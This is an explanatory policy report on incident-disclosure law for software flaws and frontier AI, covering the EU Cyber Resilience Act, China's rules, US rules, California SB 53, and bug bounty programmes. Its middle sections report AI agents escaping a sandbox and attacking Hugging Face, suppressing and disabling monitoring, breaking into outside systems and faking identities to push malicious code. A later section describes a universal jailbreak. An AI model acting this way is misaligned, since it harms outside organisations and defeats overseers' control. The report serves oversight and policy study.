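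Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue. As with drug side effects, a company can report a flaw without adding to its liability, though customers can still sue over the flaw itself.

### When a maker is "aware"

The time limit for reporting starts when the maker becomes aware of the attack or incident. Under the European Commission's guidance, a maker is aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. It does not need to know the cause, the extent of the damage or who the attacker is. Suppose a customer reports at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon that unknown programs are copying data from its devices. The maker must assess the report at once, and if it waits until Monday, it may already be late.

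If the same message arrives on Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, the reporting period does not start before Monday, because the Act does not require weekend staff. A maker that monitors its products around the clock therefore faces earlier deadlines than one that monitors them only during working hours. This is a mild version of the economists' worry that a duty to disclose discourages companies from looking for problems.

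Makers also have no duty to search their older products for flaws, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act resembles section 8(e) of the US chemicals law in this respect. But a software maker has less control over what it learns, because a customer complaint or a press story can start the time limit for reporting.

### From the first warning to the final report

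Suppose an Irish company makes door locks that people open with their phones, and sells them in 12 EU countries. At 9 a.m. on Monday 2 November, it becomes reasonably certain that burglars are exploiting a flaw in the locks. It releases a fix on 20 November.

| Step | Deadline | What the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tuesday 3 November, 9 a.m. | That attackers are exploiting a flaw, and the countries where it knows the lock is on sale |
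| Notification | Thursday 5 November, 9 a.m. | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, what it has done, what users can do, and how sensitive the information is |
| Final report | 4 December | The flaw's severity and impact, details of the fix, and anything it knows about the attackers |

The final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the notification. For an exploited flaw, it is due 14 days after a fix or another protective measure becomes available, so a maker that never produces such a measure does not have to file a final report, although the authorities can ask for an interim one.

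The company files each report on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and Ireland's national incident response team at the same time, and the Irish team must pass it on without delay to the teams in the other 11 countries. National teams also give the authorities that police product safety the information they need for enforcement. The company must also tell affected users, but the Commission accepts that the company can leave out technical details that would help attackers. If the company is slow to tell users, the national team may tell them itself.

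The Irish team can delay passing on the report only in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows a delay because of a report's contents if sharing would do more harm than good, even with limits on how recipients handle the information. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

- The maker expects to have a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours. If it misses that date, the team must share the report.
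- The report contains enough to build an attack.
- The team can give the others enough information to protect people without sending the whole report.
- The team is acting as go-between in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way.

The team can also withhold a report from a country whose own response team has suffered a breach or cannot keep secrets, and it can stop using the website if attackers have compromised it. ENISA can still see the report in all these cases, but it gets only an outline if the maker indicates, for example, that spreading the details would create an imminent and serious risk.

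### The first months

ENISA's reporting website opened on the day the duty to report began. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that companies have to type each notification into a form because their software cannot submit one automatically. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is not due until September 2028, so it may be some time before outsiders can judge how many makers comply.

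An early test came in October 2026, when hackers broke into refrigerator controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets. *EU cyber law won't force fixes for fridge controllers hit in French attack* (Martin, 2026) reports that the hackers forced some units into a continuous defrost cycle at 50°C, and that the shops lost food worth tens of millions of euros. One manufacturer, Copeland, acknowledged a flaw in a discontinued generation of its controllers. ENISA explained that makers must report attacks on products they no longer support, but need not repair those products.

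More attacks followed on 1 and 2 November. By then incidents had affected several EU countries, according to *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026), a notice from CERT-SE, Sweden's response team. WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) reported that EU authorities had issued a joint warning reminding makers of their new duty.

Even without the Act, the authorities would have learned that supermarkets were throwing away food. A maker's report could identify the flaw the attackers had used and list where else the controllers were on sale, so that other countries could warn their shops. But if nobody will repair the product, the most useful advice is to disconnect it from the internet, which the French agency had recommended within days.

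### The fear of a government store of flaws

In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, 56 security experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab signed an open letter objecting to the reporting duty, according to EFF, a digital rights group that also signed. They argued in the letter (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*, 2023) that dozens of agencies would have access to a live database of unrepaired flaws, which would attract attackers, and that governments could use the flaws for spying. They also feared that makers would be less willing to hear from researchers if each report led to several government notifications.

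| What the experts asked for | What the final Act does |
|---|---|
| A ban on using reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attacks | The articles on reporting contain no such ban |
| Reports only after a fix is public, within 72 hours | Keeps the 24-hour warning, but lets national teams delay sharing it |
| No duty to report flaws exploited only in good-faith research | Agrees, in its preamble |
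| The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, as the baseline | The articles on reporting do not mention it, but they treat coordinated disclosure as a reason for delay |

The Act partly addresses the worry about attackers. Makers give only a general description of the flaw in the first three days, and provide a detailed account after a fix or other protection exists. Someone who broke into the database would therefore find only general descriptions of flaws that still lack such protection. But the experts had already pointed out that a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists.

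The Act does much less to prevent spying. A national response team that receives a report could pass it to its country's intelligence service without breaking the reporting articles. The damage is limited mainly because the duty to report applies only to flaws that an attacker is already using. The maker therefore has a strong reason to repair each flaw in the database, and a spy may not be able to rely on it for long. An agency would gain far more from flaws that nobody else had found.

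### China's 48-hour rule

China's government also receives reports of those flaws. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that makes network products must report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

The rules also generally bar researchers from revealing a flaw before the maker has a fix, so a researcher in China cannot put pressure on a slow maker by setting a 90-day deadline, the way Project Zero does. Researchers may not publish tools for exploiting a flaw, or give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

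An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used free software, and told the software's maintainers in November 2021. That was good practice under coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the government.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including some connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft had argued in 2022 that the rule probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws.

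This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Cary and Del Rosso showed that intelligence officers could get the reports, but not that they used them in attacks. Microsoft's argument relied on timing, but hackers with more money or skill would also have found more flaws. Still, the experts who objected to the European draft were worried about this kind of access, and the Chinese rule gives a government much more valuable material than the European one does.

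### Duties that start with an attack

American law has mainly placed reporting duties on the victims of attacks rather than the makers of flawed products. Under a 2023 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, a listed company must publicly disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. If hackers strike on 2 March and the company decides on Friday 20 March that the attack is material, it has until Thursday 26 March to disclose it. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay, and the attorney general can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

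The rule is meant to inform investors, so it is a poor way to learn about software flaws. A company must describe the attack and its likely effect on the business, but need not give technical details that would interfere with its response. An attack that costs $5 million may be material to a small company and trivial to a large one, even if the attackers exploited the same flaw in both cases. Publicity can also give attackers leverage. In November 2023, before companies had to comply with the rule, a ransomware gang complained to the regulator that one of its victims had not disclosed the attack.

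The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, is better suited to defence. It requires organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about a substantial attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. But the duty takes effect only through a final rule from CISA. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 that would have covered about 316,000 organisations, then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. Even on that timetable, the duty would have started more than four years after Congress passed the law.

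Breach-notification laws are older, and researchers have measured their effect. California's took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. A company that loses certain personal data, such as Social Security numbers, must tell the people affected, who can then watch their accounts or block new loans in their names. The cost and embarrassment of notifying people also give companies a reason to protect the data.

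In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared consumers' complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 across states that adopted these laws at different times. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so identity theft as a whole would have fallen by around 2%.

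The true effect may be larger, because people who receive a letter are more likely to notice a theft and complain about it, which would hide some of the improvement. But the letters arrive after the data has gone, and they can help only people who act on them.

### What each trigger reveals

The event that triggers a duty to report matters more than the number of hours allowed for reporting. Suppose every duty is already in force and a manufacturer sells an internet router in China, the EU and the United States. Its engineers discover a flaw on 1 March 2026, attackers start using it in June, and the manufacturer confirms the attacks on 10 July. In August, the attackers use the flaw to steal patient records from an American hospital owned by a listed company.

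| Duty | Event that starts it | First report due | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's vulnerability rule | The maker discovers the flaw on 1 March | 3 March | China's industry ministry |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker confirms attacks on 10 July | 11 July | ENISA and a national response team |
| Critical-infrastructure law | The hospital recognises the attack on 5 August | 8 August | CISA |
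| Securities rule | The hospital's owner decides on 20 August that the attack is material | 26 August | Investors and the public |
| State breach law | The hospital discovers the theft of patient records | Varies by state | The patients |

China's government learns of the flaw four months before the EU does, and three months before attackers begin to use it. A government could use that time to protect people by pressing the maker for a fix, or to spy by breaking into routers.

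Requiring reports only for flaws that attackers have exploited keeps the number of reports manageable, since attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. The European authorities can give each report some attention, while a government that hears about every flaw has to work out which ones matter. The disadvantage is that somebody usually has to suffer an attack, and somebody has to detect it, before the authorities hear anything, so an attack that leaves no trace does not trigger the duty.

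Victims and software makers can report different facts. A hospital that has been attacked knows what the attackers stole and how long its wards were disrupted, but it may never discover which flaw let them in. The software's maker knows the flaw but often not who has suffered from it. The EU collects both kinds of report, since a separate law, the NIS2 directive, requires many important organisations to report significant incidents. Lawmakers writing rules on AI incidents face a similar choice between seeking reports from the developer and from the people who use its models.

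Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting unexploited flaws and near misses is voluntary. Anyone may report them without taking on new obligations. ENISA plans to accept these reports through its website in a later phase.

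## What frontier AI developers disclose, by choice and by law

Several frontier developers had near misses in 2026. In the best-known cases, their models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests, with no reported deaths or injuries. US law required little disclosure of such events. According to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026, no federal law deals specifically with companies that develop highly capable AI, and they have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. General laws apply in some cases, such as the securities rule on material cyberattacks, which covers only public companies.

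### What developers publish by choice

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. They also publish frontier AI frameworks, which explain how a company will look for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Both began as voluntary documents. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, the California Legislature found that frameworks had become a best practice among the major developers, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

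Some voluntary disclosures follow an accident. After its models attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations, according to a company statement in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

Federal policy has also relied on promises. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer that breaks it faces no legal penalty. California Governor Gavin Newsom has accused President Trump of leaving AI regulation "up to the companies themselves" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026).

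The public learns little from system cards about models that a company uses only internally, because companies normally publish the cards when they release a model. A developer may train and test a model and use it in its own research for months before customers can use it, or may never release it. Two OpenAI models were involved in the July attack, and the company had not released one of them, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so someone who had read every OpenAI system card would have known nothing about that model.

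Outsiders also cannot tell whether a system card covers every test the company ran, so they cannot treat its silence as bad news.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in 2026 and made part of this voluntary practice mandatory. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places stricter duties on "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

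A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the legal requirement.

The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and decides how to test for them. It can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. For example, it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise of 20 days of testing by outsiders.

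Release also triggers the duty to publish these summaries. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate or help develop it does not count as release. For models in internal use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The summaries sent to the office are confidential, and the office must restrict access to staff who need to see them.

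The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A ban on lying is one of the conditions under which economists expect voluntary disclosure to work.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or not, to report critical safety incidents. Any of these events qualifies:

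- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

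A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

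These definitions exclude many events that a government might want to hear about. The theft of a powerful model's weights, for example, is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to death or injury, even though the thieves could strip out the model's safeguards and use it for years. If a model helps someone plan a biological weapon and the police arrest him before he makes it, the developer may also have nothing to report, because nobody has come to harm. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) already refers to revelations about apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons.

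Deception is the only trigger that does not require someone to have been harmed. But the developer has to judge whether the model's behaviour was deceptive and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Chemical companies have similar room for judgement under section 8(e).

### Deadlines, secrecy and fines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

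The state's incident report form includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may send corrections later but do not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only developers' reports. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request.

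In the documents they must publish, developers may black out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The clause that allows these redactions does not require anyone outside the company to approve them first.

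SB 53 gives special protection to employees in California who assess or manage risk, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI testing organisation METR. Employers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a newspaper. General labour law protects other California employees who report a violation of SB 53, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

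Large developers must also let these risk staff report concerns anonymously within the company, and send them monthly updates on any investigation. This process helps more when managers do not know about a danger than when they know and would rather not report it. In the second case, the employee can go to the attorney general.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The clause that sets the fine covers only large developers, so a smaller company must report incidents but does not face this penalty if it doesn't.

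Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, critics objected that the state had no systematic way to check compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

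California's SB 53 has inspired similar legislation in New York and Illinois (SB 315), according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much like SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires more detail in their frameworks. The added detail may make vague promises harder to write.

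The European Union's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A code of practice explains one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies by other adequate means.

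| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police | As above |
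| California, SB 53 | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | As above |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Civil penalty |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office | Enforcement by the European Commission, due from August 2026 |
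| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | European AI Office | As above |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days | European AI Office | As above |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office | As above |

Europe's reporting triggers are broader than California's. A developer whose model weights are stolen has five days to tell the AI Office, even if no one is hurt, but may never have to report the theft in California. Serious harm to one person's health can also trigger a report in Europe.

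In Europe, after the first report, a developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. It then has 60 days to file a final report on the root cause, the chain of events and what it has done to prevent a repeat. It must also tell businesses and people who use its models how to report incidents, which could alert it to some of the harm it would otherwise miss.

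The code also comes closer to a duty to test. Signatories should normally have independent evaluators examine each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer. Evaluators should have enough access and time, and the code recommends at least 20 business days for evaluation before release.

A separate part of the EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems, which include some AI used in sensitive settings, to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities. It does not require them to tell the public.

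### The Hugging Face attack

The main test of these rules came in July 2026, when AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, escaped an environment meant to isolate them. The agents, built on OpenAI's experimental models, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the attack. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 took part in the attack.

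According to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts, the attack took place on 11–13 July. The victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it announced this the next day.

California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's text, an autonomous attack on an outside company is not, by itself, a critical safety incident. No injuries were reported, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe as the law defines it. The remaining provision covers only deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and the agents' main target was another company.

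A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference. Even if the law had covered the attack, the 15 days would have started when OpenAI discovered it, and OpenAI went public a day later. The important delay came earlier, during the week when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that the agents had escaped. If he is right, the main failure was in monitoring, which a reporting deadline would not fix.

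A legal duty to disclose could still have given the government better information. OpenAI decided for itself what to publish about the attack, and its later dispute with the state shows that officials thought it had left out a lot.

A later finding came closer to SB 53's deception trigger. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether SB 53 required a report depends on whether the agents did this deceptively and how much it raised the risk of catastrophe. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one, because the reports are confidential.

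### How other incidents came to light

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so the earliest case may have taken more than three months to become public. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Lemieux and Abouzeid explain that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, when in fact they did. In one test, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed.

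The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its records, or to publish what it already knew. In either case, Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself, even though doing so somewhat harmed its reputation. The remedy for the delay depends on its cause. Anthropic needed better monitoring if it did not notice the break-ins for months, but a duty to report would have helped if it noticed and said nothing.

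Others disclosed incidents that the developers had not. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no commercial reason to withhold the results, tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol between 25 and 28 July, deliberately giving them internet access. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs (8%). In one case, they created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project, but the volunteer refused. Because the internet access was deliberate, the test does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

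An independent laboratory found activity from as early as March, four months before the Hugging Face attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that agents doing ordinary research tasks had probed public data providers for weaknesses when they could not get the data in the normal way. Bonta's office says OpenAI and outsiders have since identified further cases, including alleged unauthorised access to government databases holding sensitive health information.

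Competitors can also disclose one another's problems. In October, the AI company Cohere said that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to The Vanguard USA. Cohere had something to gain from making the claim. It could run the test only because it had access to the model, and outsiders cannot examine models that developers keep to themselves.

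These cases are a poor guide to which developer is most dangerous. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that disclosure determines which incidents researchers can study. A company with no known incidents may run its tests more safely, or it may monitor them less closely and publish less. Until the law applies the same rules to all developers, those that monitor most closely and report most fully will tend to have the worst records.

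### What companies tell investors

Securities law already requires listed companies to disclose important risks, including those from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, the company had made filings both before and after the incident.

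The researchers classified each incident and each AI risk in the filings into one of 24 types, such as privacy violations or security flaws. They checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk before the incident and in its next filing. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about harmful chatbot output before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But it did not warn them, before or after, about the type of harm that followed when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

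In half of the 1,901 cases (950), the company never disclosed the type of risk. In 845 it disclosed the risk both before and after, and in 99 only afterwards. In the remaining seven, it disclosed the risk beforehand but dropped it from the next filing.

Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and false output, which can cost the company money directly, but for 2% of incidents that damaged society, such as disinformation. Chance does not explain this difference. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29% of social harms counted as disclosed in advance, compared with 1% in the actual data.

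Matching by type of risk can overstate how much the companies disclosed, since a general sentence about AI errors can count as disclosure of a particular accident. The companies reported actual incidents much less often, disclosing only 33 of the 1,901 (1.7%). In another 23 cases, they revised a warning to refer to the technology, product or harm involved. After one incident, Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the incident had happened.

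Companies now disclose more types of risk. The share of incidents involving a type of risk they never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although for social harms it has stayed close to 100%. The improvement began after ChatGPT's release and coincided with several new rules, and the study cannot separate their effects.

The study relied on AI models for most of the classification, although a person who checked a sample of 100 incidents largely agreed with them. A more serious limit for frontier AI is that the study covers only companies registered with the securities regulator, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

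The results weaken one argument against new disclosure duties, that investors' interests are enough because harm to others eventually costs the company money. Only some harm does, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and companies tend to disclose that harm. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that authorities could get companies to disclose more harms by fining them for those harms, or that the law could require companies to disclose harm to others whether or not it costs them money.

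### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. The state says OpenAI replied with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta sued on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

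The suit relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from practices he calls risky. He also accuses the company of making deceptive promises about safety. General consumer law can therefore apply to some of what a company says about its models, even when SB 53 does not require it to report an incident.

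Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases. If that is correct, few of the incidents have been described publicly. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct the problem, and that the suit appeared to single it out for something every major AI laboratory had identified. The second claim has some merit, since Anthropic's models also attacked outside organisations during tests. But the Hugging Face attack differed in scale, and Bonta's complaint concerns how OpenAI ran its tests as well as what its agents did.

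The case could make companies less willing to publish, because Bonta used OpenAI's own publications as evidence against it. He cited its October report on disabled monitoring and a research paper, published a month later, on how much harder capable models are to supervise. But he also cited OpenAI's lack of transparency, so silence carries a legal risk too. A clear duty to report would reduce this problem, because a company could not avoid the risk by keeping quiet. It would help more if the law also stopped the state from treating a report as an admission.

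### Proposals for stricter rules

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom announced recommendations from his administration for strengthening California's law. He had asked for them after the summer's incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several that bear on disclosure:

- Developers would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report critical safety incidents, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
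- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.
- Licensed auditors would test models, and the state might assign them to companies so that the companies no longer choose their own.

The broader trigger matters more than the shorter deadline, because under the current definition of a critical safety incident, a developer would have no duty to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A 48-hour deadline would help when other organisations need to protect themselves quickly, but a company may not know much by then. The EU code deals with this by requiring updates, which SB 53 leaves optional.

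Auditors could address the objection that nobody checks what developers report. Under a California proposal, they would work throughout a model's development and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Their scrutiny would therefore cover unreleased models too. Independence is a concern. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories in order to keep working with them. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about losing a client.

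California has already passed two laws that prepare for this system. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The new recommendations would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo continuing audits, and would let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

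Anthropic said it was encouraged that the recommendations had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but it did not endorse each proposal. Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, made the statement; he had helped write the Carnegie report. In its response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said it would work with the attorney general on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry", but did not say whether those standards should include a duty to report near misses.

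The Carnegie report, published a week before the recommendations, supports a more gradual approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that hasty rules may lock in policies that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. It favours trusting developers to design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence and giving governments the means to verify it. But it says California should make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case suggests that this is not yet happening.

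In Congress, one bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. Companies would have to report a near miss even if it did not meet SB 53's test of catastrophic risk. Another proposal would impose a duty of care on developers and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that they were taking precautions against harm.

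Opponents of broad duties have succeeded before. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill. Newsom vetoed it, then signed the narrower SB 53 the following year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The Frontier Model Forum still argues for narrow triggers, but in 2026 a trigger narrow enough to exclude trivial events also excluded the year's most serious known attack by AI agents.

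The recommendations were not yet law in early December, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that urges listeners to support the plan, Wiblin thought Congress was unlikely to override California's rules and saw a court challenge as the bigger risk.

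## Reporting flaws in AI models found by outsiders

Developers' incident reports can cover only what the developers notice. Outsiders also find flaws, because anyone can open a chatbot and look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its safeguards. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. His evidence included redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that he received only an automated reply.

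### What happens to a report today

Google asks people to report harmful answers through its products. Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, tried this and found two routes. They could press a thumbs-down button and label an answer unsafe, or fill in a form about unlawful content. Neither let them describe how they had obtained the answer, and neither came with a promise of action.

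OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks. As recently as August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. OpenAI has raised its reward for a similar discovery from $25,000 to $50,000.

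Researchers must apply to join these programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from revealing a jailbreak without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* has a similar agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic sets itself no deadline in its programme, though it sets one for other companies when it finds flaws in their software. A prompt that extracts weapons advice may deserve more secrecy than a software flaw, but that does not explain why researchers can't mention a jailbreak that no longer works.

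The two companies treat other kinds of harm differently. OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 but excluded jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear, separate fix.

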